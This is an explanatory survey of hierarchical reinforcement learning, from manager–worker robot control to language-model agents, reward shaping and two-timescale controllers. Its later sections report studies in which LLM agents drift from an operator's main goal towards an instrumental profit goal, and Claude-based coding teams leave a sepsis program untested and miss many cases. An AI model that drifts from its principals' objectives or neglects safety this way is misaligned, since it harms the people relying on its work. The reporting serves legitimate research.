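The manager may also choose a subgoal that the worker cannot reach. The ant cannot reach any subgoal on the far side of the chasm until the block is in place, and getting as close as possible may mean walking over the edge. Early in training, the worker can reach hardly any subgoals. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a poor result then does not show whether the manager chose a bad subgoal or the worker failed at a good one.

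HAC addresses this problem by penalizing missed subgoals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) describes a procedure in which the program occasionally tests a subgoal by switching off the random noise that the worker normally adds to its actions to explore. If the worker still misses the subgoal, the program adds an entry with a penalty to the manager's records. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses the same technique and explains that it teaches the manager the value of subgoals beyond the worker's current ability. However, the penalty can become outdated, since the old entry still counts against a subgoal even if the worker can later reach it easily.

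### Learning while the other level changes

Outdated records are a wider problem, because both methods learn repeatedly from stored experience. Suppose the manager once set a subgoal of moving 10 units and the worker, still unskilled, moved only 3. The record that a subgoal of 10 leads to a move of 3 becomes false as the worker improves. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the manager has trouble separating the effects of its own choices from those of the worker's progress. The worker has a similar problem, because the subgoals it must learn to reach keep changing as the manager learns.

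Dayan and Hinton let managers learn only from moves in which every level below had obeyed. Relabelling also keeps the records of other moves, but changes their subgoals. HAC replaces the requested subgoal with the state the worker actually reached, so the record now shows a request for 3 leading to 3, which will remain true for any worker good enough to reach 3. HAC also relabels the worker's own goals. *Curious Hierarchical Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as pretending afterwards that the state reached was the goal, which gives the worker at least one success to learn from.

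HIRO instead looks for the subgoal that would make today's worker repeat the recorded actions. If μ(s, g) is the worker's current action in state s with subgoal g, the program picks the g that maximises

−½ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²,

where the aᵢ are the recorded actions and gᵢ is what remains of g at step i. It tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the movement that actually happened and eight random variations on that movement. The answer in the example might be 4 instead of 3, if today's worker would make the same movements when asked for 4.

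HIRO did fairly well without this correction on the easier tasks, but the correction clearly helped in Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, so that the manager didn't have to adapt to a changing worker. This worked better than HIRO in Ant Gather, so the correction was not perfect. It worked worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning as the ant reached new parts of the environment.

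The evidence conflicts on which relabelling method is better. Levy and colleagues found that HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both kinds of relabelling sped up learning in the U-shaped ant maze, but HIRO's did better. The ranking probably depends on the task and on details such as whether the worker is rewarded for getting closer to its goal or only for reaching it.

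### Timed subgoals

Relabelling corrects for where the worker ended up, but not for when it got there. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) gives the example of returning a tennis ball. A manager may find a sequence of racket positions that meets the ball at the right moment. If the worker then learns to reach those positions faster, it improves by its own standard but makes the overall result worse, because the racket arrives too early and the manager has to find a new sequence.

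In the HiTS method, the manager specifies both a subgoal and a number of steps, Δt. The worker receives a reward of 1 if it is close to the subgoal exactly Δt steps later and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by arriving early. The manager receives the environment's rewards over those steps, minus a fixed penalty for issuing a subgoal. Without this penalty, it might issue subgoals constantly and lose the benefit of planning over longer periods.

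Gürtler and colleagues proved that timed subgoals and relabelling together give the manager a stable learning problem if the robot does not influence the rest of the environment. A racket influences a ball only when they touch, so the manager can learn to end a subgoal at the moment of contact, and the assumption then holds between contacts. The proof also requires that the manager's reward not depend on the robot's actions, and that it depend on the robot's position only when a subgoal ends. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a manager that has to account for penalties during a subgoal, such as from a bomb halfway along the route. In experiments, HiTS was competitive on four standard tasks and solved three new ones with moving elements, on which an earlier subgoal-based method did not learn stable solutions.

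### A manager that counts the worker's losses

Kreidieh and colleagues changed the manager's objective. Their method, CHER, adds the worker's expected return to it with a weight λ:

J′_manager = J_manager + λJ_worker.

Suppose one subgoal would give the manager an expected reward of 1 but the worker a return of −60, because the worker never gets close to it. Another would give the manager 0.5 and the worker −5. At λ = 0, the manager chooses the first subgoal. At λ = 0.01, the subgoals score 0.40 and 0.45, so it chooses the second. To train the manager to make this choice, the program calculates how a small change in the subgoal would alter the worker's return and adjusts the manager's network accordingly.

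The tests covered Ant Gather, the ant maze, a two-legged robot dribbling a football and a single-lane road with some automated cars. On the road, the reward favoured high average speeds and penalised hard acceleration by the automated cars. For two tasks Kreidieh and colleagues reported the best average return over ten training runs:

| Task | Without the worker's return (λ = 0) | With it |
|---|---|---|
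| Ant Gather | 3.04 ± 0.54 | 4.10 ± 0.18 |
| Single-lane road | 3,852 ± 200 | 4,546 ± 431 |

In both tasks, CHER improved more slowly at first. On the road, the automated cars learned to leave gaps that stopped waves of congestion from spreading. A car that opens a gap has to drive more slowly for a while, but traffic as a whole then moves faster. In the football task, CHER needed half as many steps as HIRO. In the maze, CHER made no difference when the target was straight ahead, but for harder targets it learned several hundred thousand steps sooner than the version with λ = 0.

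The weight λ has to be small. Kreidieh and colleagues used values between 0.005 and 0.02, and larger ones slowed training or stopped it, as a manager rewarded mainly for the worker's score should set goals that require almost nothing. With any λ above 0, the manager no longer maximises the environment's reward alone. Given unlimited training, a manager with λ = 0 should do at least as well with the same worker, so the higher scores come from easier learning.

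### Paying the worker the manager's advantage

It is also possible to change the worker's reward instead. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did so for teams in which each worker is a separate agent. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours, and in the simplest version one manager sends each of them a goal every α steps. The worker's reward contains neither the distance to a subgoal nor the environment's reward. It is the manager's advantage,

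Aⱼ = Rⱼ + γV(sⱼ₊₁) − V(sⱼ),

divided by α and paid at each of the α steps. Rⱼ is the environment's reward to that worker during interval j, and V is the manager's value function. The advantage is positive when an interval turns out better than the manager's estimate.

One test task offers a choice between a gain now and a larger gain later. Ten agents look for resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource for an immediate reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which makes the episode last longer. Suppose the manager values the current state at 10. Consuming gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 7, so without discounting the advantage is 2 + 7 − 10 = −1. Delivering gives no reward but leads to a state worth 12, so the advantage is +2. A worker rewarded by the environment therefore prefers to consume, while one rewarded with the advantage prefers to deliver.

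Marzi and colleagues proved that a worker that maximises this reward also maximises the return of the whole task. The central step is that the value terms cancel when the advantages are added up:

A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + … = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … − V(s₀).

The last term depends only on the starting state and the old policies, so the worker cannot change it. Anything that raises the sum on the left therefore raises the return on the right. V does not have to be accurate for the terms to cancel, but it must stay the same.

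The proof needs several assumptions:

- **Discount factors near 1 and short intervals.** The worker discounts every step, while the manager discounts once per interval. If the worker's γ is 0.9 and an interval lasts ten steps, the worker gives the next interval a weight of 0.35 where a manager with γ = 0.99 gives it 0.99. The value terms then no longer cancel, and errors in V can affect the worker's choice.
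- **Fixed policies at the other levels.** In practice, Marzi and colleagues train all levels at once to save data, so V changes while the worker learns. They cite earlier experiments in which this did no harm. Even when the assumption holds, each level is only the best match for the others, and a different combination of manager and worker might be better still.
- **Identical agents.** All agents have the same kinds of observations and actions and the same reward function, which rules out mixed teams.
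- **A fixed hierarchy.** In the three-level version, an agent can move from one sub-manager to another during an episode, but the proof treats the first arrangement as permanent. That version also averages rewards over groups, so it assumes that the agents are cooperating.

The foraging results show how much the worker's reward matters. These are average returns over eight runs, all with the same two-level hierarchy:

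| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Advantage plus environment's reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Environment's reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, every competing method learned to maximise each agent's own reward. Adding the environment's reward to the advantage was enough to bring that behaviour back. On the easy version, this mixture scored highest, although its results varied a lot between runs. In a second task, where robots earned a reward as soon as they visited a new cell, the choice between the advantage and the environment's reward hardly mattered. With seven robots, the average returns were 121 and 117 respectively. The advantage seems to help most when agents have to give something up first.

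### How much of the benefit was exploration

Hierarchical agents solved the ant tasks when single-level agents could not. The hierarchy may have made the tasks easier to learn from a given set of data, but the manager's subgoals also send the ant to places it would rarely reach by moving its joints at random, which could also explain the success. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two effects on four ant tasks, including the maze and Ant Push.

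A single-level "shadow" agent trained alongside HIRO, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. It learned from rewards added up over three steps instead of one. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. Multi-step rewards alone were not enough, since a single-level agent without HIRO's data made almost no progress.

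The next experiment removed the manager. In one method, a single-level agent pursued the environment's reward, but a second agent sometimes took over for several steps and headed for a random goal. In another, five agents with the same objective took turns. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. The method with random goals matched it even in Ant Push, so a single-level policy can learn to walk left around the block once the data include enough examples. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit in these tasks came from better exploration. They limited this conclusion to the designs and tasks they had tested, and did not examine whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks.

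The foraging results of Marzi and colleagues are also relevant to this question, although they did not test it directly. On the hard version, the teams that scored 1,168 and 375 both had a manager that sent goals every five steps, so a manager alone did not produce the higher score. The difference came from the workers' reward. That reward may still have worked partly through exploration, because a team that delivers resources gets longer episodes and so sees more of what happens later.

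## Language-model agents that plan in subgoals

A language-model agent is a program that acts by writing text. On each turn, the language model reads a description of its situation and writes one action, such as opening a fridge or clicking a button on a web page. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads on the next turn. The ant's manager and worker were separate neural networks, but one language model can do both jobs because a subgoal is text that it writes and later reads.

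A task can take dozens of turns, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that training commonly sets the discount factor γ to 1, since every episode is finite. A useful detour is then not penalized for delaying the reward. The harder problem is credit assignment, which means determining which actions helped when an agent succeeds after, say, forty of them.

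### One model, three decisions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the household task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" as an example. An agent without explicit subgoals may head for the cabinet before it has picked up or cleaned the cup. Going to the sink first takes extra actions and earns no immediate reward, but the task fails without it.

On every turn in HiPER, the model writes SWITCH or KEEP, then the current subgoal, then a single action. It copies the subgoal from the previous turn after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. Because the model writes from left to right, the action can depend on the subgoal. In the cup task, the agent might keep the subgoal of finding a cup for several turns, then switch to cleaning it, and later switch to the cabinet subgoal.

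A subgoal here works much like an option whose stopping rule is the choice between SWITCH and KEEP. But the agent has no fixed list of subgoals and doesn't commit to a whole plan in advance.

### Splitting the credit

HiPER learns two value functions. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s. V_low(s, o) is the expected return when it is pursuing subgoal o in that state. Each of the three decisions gets its own learning signal from these values.

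For an action, the basic signal is

r + γV_next − V_low(s, o),

where V_next is V_low(s′, o) if the agent keeps its subgoal in the next state s′, and V_high(s′) if it switches there. Suppose that V_low is 0.60 just before the agent washes the cup, and that it then switches with V_high at 0.75. With no reward yet and γ = 1, washing the cup gets a credit of 0.15. Earlier actions under the same subgoal also receive part of this credit.

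The program treats all the turns spent on a subgoal as one step when it evaluates the choice of that subgoal. If the subgoal lasts k turns, the basic signal is the reward collected during those turns, plus γᵏ times V_high at the end, minus V_high at the start. If V_high was 0.50 when the agent decided to clean the cup, the signal for that decision is 0.25.

The signal for switching compares a fresh start with the old subgoal in the same state:

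(q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)),

where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability that the model gave to SWITCH. If a new subgoal is worth 0.8, the old one 0.5 and β is 0.3, switching gets +0.21 and keeping gets −0.09. Either way, the model becomes more likely to switch in similar situations.

All three signals come from the environment's reward, and the agent earns nothing extra for reaching a subgoal. The value functions cover the whole remaining task. In the two-room maze, V_high would supply the exit values of −2 and −6 at the end of Exit, so the robot would have a reason to walk to the farther door. Both levels serve the task's objective, provided that the estimates are good. Peng and colleagues proved that the learning signal is unbiased if both value functions are exact and the method uses full returns. Under similar assumptions, the signal for actions is no noisier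 than in flat training, which has no subgoal level.

### Gains over flat training

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are flat training methods.

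| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER's advantage over GiGPO tended to be larger on tasks with several dependent parts. When the 7B model had to fetch and place two objects, HiPER succeeded in 95.5% of cases and GiGPO in 79.2%. With one object, the rates were 100% and 97.7%. The smaller model's gain on WebShop is less certain, because HiPER's results there had a standard deviation of 9 points.

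HiPER also learned faster, with the 7B model passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with roughly 140 for PPO and GRPO. The model was not told which subgoals to use. It switched subgoals increasingly often early in training, then later kept each one for several turns. HiPER differs from the flat methods in both its output format and its credit rule, so the gains in the table reflect the combined effect of both.

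### Good plans that the agent cannot carry out

An agent with sensible subgoals can still fail by clicking the wrong button. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites. To isolate execution, they gave the agent plans based on experts' annotations. Even with these plans, OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks.

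With planning errors largely removed, 63.6% of tasks still failed. In ordinary use, the agent writes its own plan, and planning and execution can both go wrong in the same task, so this figure is not the share of failures due to execution there. Either way, small errors compound quickly. An agent that completes each subgoal with a probability of 0.73 will finish a plan of three subgoals only 39% of the time.

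The model's own plans were more often too detailed than incomplete. When it planned in ordinary language, 60.6% of the expert steps had an exact match, 29.5% were split into several smaller steps, and 4.2% were missing. These plans averaged 5.5 subgoals and took 11.9 actions, compared with 3.0 and 7.1 for the expert plans. Plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, were shorter, and the agent carried them out almost as well as the expert plans.

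During execution, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page, and 16.7% led away from the task's website. When the agent went directly to a web address, the page did not exist 32% of the time. One round of replanning after a failure raised the success rate substantially, even though the new plans resembled the expert plans less. By then the agent had seen the website, so it could choose subgoals that worked there. The other two models, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5, completed 29.2% and 17.3% of tasks with expert plans. All three were low-cost models from 2025, and gpt-5-nano also judged the results, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that execution was difficult.

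### Losing sight of the task

An agent can also drift gradually from its intended goal over a long interaction, which Park and Kwon (2026) call objective drift in *Multi²*. They attribute it to small execution errors that accumulate until the agent's situation no longer fits the original plan. The growing context also contributes, because the original instructions may eventually fall outside the text the model can read.

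Multi² divides the work between two agents, a planner and an executor. The planner reads the task and the current observation and writes a subgoal. The executor reads the observation and the subgoal, and acts until the subgoal ends. The planner then rereads the task before writing the next subgoal. Each subgoal is therefore based on the original instructions, but the executor can't see them, so it can't check whether its subgoal still makes sense.

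The two agents also have different training objectives. The planner learns to imitate subgoals from expert examples without using rewards, so any foresight it has comes from the examples. The executor learns to maximise discounted rewards, first from recorded interactions and then from its own. During the second stage, a penalty keeps its policy close to the one it learned from the recordings.

Park and Kwon found that Multi² outperformed earlier agents on three sets of interactive tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, its scores held up better on long tasks than those of two earlier agents, one hierarchical and one not. This result is only indirect evidence about drift, because longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

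### A temporary goal that outlasts its purpose

A more direct test gives the agent two goals that require opposite actions and measures which one it follows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent first had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion, so that it could make larger environmental investments. Profit was an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing only for the sake of another. Buying oil shares works against the main goal, and only the later investments can justify it.

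Once the fund reached the threshold, the agent had to sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones. It received no announcement and had to check the fund's size itself. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers then measured the agent's behaviour over ten more. They ran each condition 20 times and used two scores:

- **Drift through action** compares new investments with those of an agent that never had the profit goal. If that agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission shares and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.
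- **Drift through inaction** measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in high-emission shares.

Longer profit phases led to more drift, but the four models differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no drift through action in any of 240 runs, and only a little through inaction in the hardest condition. GPT-4o also drifted, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost the right shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, and emails and news articles in favour of profit made both worse.

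Arike and colleagues ran further experiments to find the cause of the drift. When they cleared the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the instructions and the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase, so a large portfolio of the wrong shares was not the main cause. In another test, meaningless filler usually caused much less drift than a real record of profit-seeking of the same length. The researchers concluded that the models tended to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, but considered part of the evidence only suggestive.

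The models' parameters did not change during these experiments, so training had not given them a new goal. Still, any behavioural objective inferred from GPT-4o mini's trades would have to include profit. In the condition with emails and news articles, the model's output included a goal other than the main one in a large majority of runs.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and reversed the goals, so that low emissions came first and profit second. Their score also allowed for recovery, since for a fully invested fund it is the share of money currently in the wrong stocks. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and the Gemini 2.5 Flash models mostly had low drift after the switch. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the new goal but often failed to follow it fully.

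The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini ran the fund through the temporary phase and ten further steps before another model took over with the same context and portfolio. After a temporary phase of 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached zero drift within ten steps, and after 32 steps only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others invested new money for profit but kept the old environmental shares. If those shares made up half the portfolio, the drift score would be 0.5 even if every new purchase was correct.

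The instructions explicitly told the agents to use the whole budget, including shares they already held. GPT-5-mini needed this wording to follow the profit goal reliably after a takeover, but most other models improved only slightly with it or not at all. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents put a queue of patients in order, all but two of the newer models recovered fully after a similar takeover. How long a temporary goal persists depends on the setting as well as the model.

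### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

When agents learn from rewards, a designer can write the higher objective into the rewards of both levels. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward for which subtask the agent chooses and another for how it carries that subtask out. A language model writes both rewards from instructions in ordinary language.

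Suppose a robot has to fetch some medicine and then the post, and may cross the lawn for the medicine but not for the post. The order belongs in the higher level's reward, and the rule about the lawn belongs in the lower level's. An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action. Before the robot has picked anything up, it may be in the same place on either errand, so this reward cannot forbid a step onto the lawn for the post while allowing it for the medicine.

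The two rewards are

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r_opt(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)

r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a),

where o is the current subtask and o⁻ the previous one. The term r_opt is the task reward that the agent expects to collect during the subtask, and r_p is a pseudo-reward for completing it. The terms with a tilde come from the written instructions. Qian and colleagues proved that such pairs can express strictly more than a single reward for states and actions. In their experiments, agents with these rewards completed their tasks and followed the instructions more closely.

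These terms have to be large enough to change the worker's choice. In the earlier example of a robot with a bomb in its path, the worker's return was −6 for walking through the bomb and −10.8 for going around. To make the worker go around, r̃_L has to include a penalty of more than 4.8 for walking through the bomb. If it only copied the environment's penalty of 1, the worker would still walk through the bomb.

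### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The terms with a tilde are supposed to change which behaviour is best. Sometimes a designer only wants to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, adds a reward for progress without changing the best policies. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the task is to completion. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

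F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the potentials in between cancel, as the manager's values did in the foraging task, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0 as T grows in a task that never ends. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so cannot affect which one is best. For tasks that end, setting the final state's potential to 0 has the same effect.

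For example, a plain bonus of 1 for picking up a cup would reward an agent for repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. If Φ is 1 with the cup in hand and 0 without it, and γ is 0.9, then picking up the cup earns 0.9 and dropping it on the next step earns −1, or −0.9 after discounting, for a total of 0.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose potential-based reward shaping in which a language model supplies the potential by scoring the agent's progress towards its current subgoal g. Because the shaping is potential-based, wrong scores can only slow learning down. In a check on a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same even with misleading potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward.

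Their formula needs one correction, however. It uses the same subgoal in both terms, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), so the potentials stop cancelling when the subgoal changes from g to g′. Each change leaves behind

γ(Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)).

If Φ is 1 for a finished subgoal and 0 for a new one, this amounts to a bonus for every subgoal the agent finishes. An agent that could get more subgoals from the planner could collect more bonuses. Treating the subgoal as part of the state and using γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g) solves this. With a fixed planner, the sum then cancels as before.

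The result also requires the learner to count all later rewards. If a worker stops counting when its subgoal ends after k steps, its return keeps the term γᵏΦ(s_k), which depends on where it finished. In the two-room maze, potentials of −2 and −6 at the doors would therefore act as exit values and change Exit's policy. That change would be useful, but the shaping would no longer leave the worker's best policy unchanged.

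Shaping does not protect against other planning errors. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20 small grid tasks, its plans covered only 54.8% of the reference subgoals. In a separate trial, the program that checked for completed subgoals used a different vocabulary from the planner, so the two did not work together properly.

### Delegating to a team

A language-model agent that delegates work to others has to pass on the higher objective in writing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per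 patient.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The manager split the program into eight parts, one for each coder. Testing the whole program on patient data or repairing someone else's part takes effort and doesn't help a coder finish their own subtask, but the safety goal depends on this work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote them than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

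In one version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work and gave it to every coder. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The table shows how much each version increased the share of cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that increase a statistical analysis attributed to testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

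| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Part explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The specification alone helped modestly, and not with every model. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, its effect was again inconsistent. The specification and lead together brought most models to within a few points of a single agent, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. The three behaviours explained less of the gap on that task.

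In the sepsis task, the specification did not make the coders more likely to test the whole program or discover harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. A coder could follow the specification closely and still leave the finished program untested, because testing it was nobody's subtask until the manager appointed a safety lead.

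## Recommenders and resource controllers that work on two timescales

Two levels that share the same rewards can still conflict if one adds them up over a shorter horizon. This happened to the robot in the two-room maze, and it also happens in larger systems where a central controller periodically allocates resources and local controllers decide how to use them. *Hierarchical Decentralized Stochastic Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kaza, Anantharaman and Meshram, 2025) analyses the general case, and its intended applications include energy systems and healthcare planning.

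### One budget, many controllers

The system has one global controller and N local controllers, each of which runs its own process. Time is divided into epochs of T steps. At the start of each epoch, the global controller observes the state of every process and gives each local controller a budget. Each local controller then takes T actions, which together may not use more than its budget. The budgets may not add up to more than a fixed total, B, which is the only link between the processes.

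The reward for one epoch is

R = I + Σᵢ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T−1],

where I is a reward for the allocation itself and the r's are the rewards of local process i. The value of the whole system is

V = E[R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + …],

where β is a second discount factor, which applies once per epoch.

Kaza and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the policies. In central optimisation (COpt), a single calculation sets the budgets and all the local policies together to maximise V. In federal optimisation (FOpt), each local controller maximises only its own rewards in the current epoch, and the global controller maximises V taking the local controllers' responses as given. The rewards are the same in both frameworks, but a local controller in FOpt ignores the state in which it leaves its process at the end of the epoch. Kaza and colleagues call such a policy T-myopic. With T = 1, it is the policy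 of a myopic learner.

### An upkeep action

Suppose that servicing a pump costs 2 and saves 0.5 at every later step. If an epoch lasts three steps and the controller services the pump in the first, it recovers 0.5 in each of the other two, or 1 in total. The controller therefore skips the service. It does the same in the next epoch and in every epoch after that, because each time the count starts again from zero. With an infinite horizon and γ = 0.9, the savings are worth

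0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5,

so the service leaves a profit of 2.5.

Without discounting, the service would break even in an epoch of five steps and make a profit in a longer one. If γ is below 0.8, the discounted savings are less than the service's cost of 2, even over an infinite horizon.

Like the robot at the two doors, the three-step controller lacks an exit value. At γ = 0.9, a serviced pump will save another 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 after the epoch ends. A pseudo-reward of 5 for ending the epoch with a serviced pump would therefore make the local controller service it. In FOpt, however, the global controller can only set budgets, which can stop a local controller from spending but can't make it spend on upkeep.

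### When the best use of a budget is to save it

The numerical example by Kaza and colleagues has one process, epochs of one step and a budget of 1. The process is in either a poor or a good state, and the local controller may spend its unit of budget or save it.

| State | Action | Reward now | Chance that the next state is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Save | 0.25 | 80% |
| Poor | Spend | 0.50 | 20% |
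| Good | Save | 0.75 | 80% |
| Good | Spend | 1.00 | 60% |

Spending always gives 0.25 more immediate reward, so the FOpt controller spends in both states. The COpt policy saves in the poor state and spends in the good one. Starting from the poor state, COpt has a value of 74.5 and FOpt has 66.3. Starting from the good state, COpt has 75.1 and FOpt has 67.2. These figures fit a discount factor of 0.99.

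The sacrifice of 0.25 is worthwhile because it makes a good state four times as likely at the next step. Under COpt the process is in the good state two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third under FOpt, and the average reward per step is 0.75 instead of 0.67. Saving in the poor state is better whenever the discount factor is above 0.625, so great patience isn't necessary.

In this example, the global controller can't correct the mistake because it must hand over its whole budget every epoch. If it could withhold the unit in the poor state, the local controller would have to save. A cap on spending can therefore force some sacrifices, though not one like the pump's service.

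In a second example with the same rewards, spending leads to the good state 80% of the time and saving only 50%. Both frameworks then select spending in every state. Using a short horizon does not reduce long-term reward here, because spending has the higher immediate reward and is also more likely to lead to the good state.

### The cost of autonomy

Kaza and colleagues prove four theorems about the two frameworks. The first two show that each framework has exactly one optimal value function, V_C for COpt and V_F for FOpt, which a standard iterative method can find. V_F never exceeds V_C, because COpt can choose any policies FOpt would have used. Kaza and colleagues call the difference the cost of autonomy.

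The third theorem bounds this cost. Take the budgets that are best under COpt, but let the local controllers respond to them with T-myopic policies. If V′ is the value of this combination, then

V′ ≤ V_F ≤ V_C,

and the cost of autonomy is at most V_C − V′. It follows that the frameworks have the same value exactly when the local policies in COpt are already T-myopic. The bound has limited practical use, because calculating it requires the solution of the central problem that FOpt was supposed to avoid.

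The fourth theorem gives conditions that guarantee equal values without solving the central problem. The states must be ordered from worse to better. Rewards must not fall when the state improves or the action gets larger, and a better state now must make better states more likely later. The policy that earns the most within the epoch must also lead to states at least as good as those any other policy reaches.

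The last condition is the most restrictive. It fails in the first example, where spending in the poor state earns more but usually leaves the process there. It also fails for the pump, since skipping the service earns more within the epoch but leaves the pump in a worse state. The theorem therefore applies to systems in which no local controller has to give up reward within an epoch to reach a better state at the end of it.

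### What the shorter horizon saves

In exchange, FOpt makes the local problems much smaller. Suppose there are ten processes with five states each, epochs of three steps and budgets from 0 to 3. A local controller in FOpt needs one value for each combination of its own state, its remaining budget and the step, which is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 values. In COpt, the value of a local action also depends on the joint state of all ten processes at the end of the epoch, and there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) joint states. The global controller must handle these joint states in both frameworks, so FOpt simplifies only the local calculation.

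The local controllers also become more independent, because each can calculate its policy from its own process and budget, without information about the others or about β. An engineer who replaces one pump has to recalculate that pump's policy and the global allocation, but can leave the other local policies alone. Kaza and colleagues leave tests on real systems to future work, so the size of the trade-off in practice is unknown.

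### A slow policy that sets the fast one's reward

A recommender is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a user. It usually has a short horizon because clicks arrive within seconds, while it takes weeks to learn whether a user is satisfied enough to stay. The operator cannot simply extend the horizon, because there are very few long-term results to learn from.

Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, propose learning at two speeds. A contextual bandit is a learner that observes a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action alone. It has no model of how the action changes later situations. The method uses one such learner for fast decisions and another for slow ones:

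1. The platform collects records of what it showed and which clicks and likes followed.
2. From these it trains a family of fast policies, one for each weighting of the two signals. One policy might maximise 0.8 × clicks + 0.2 × likes and another 0.4 × clicks + 0.6 × likes.
3. It tries the fast policies on different users and records the long-term result, such as whether each user has stayed.
4. From these records it trains a slow policy, whose action is to pick one of the fast policies.

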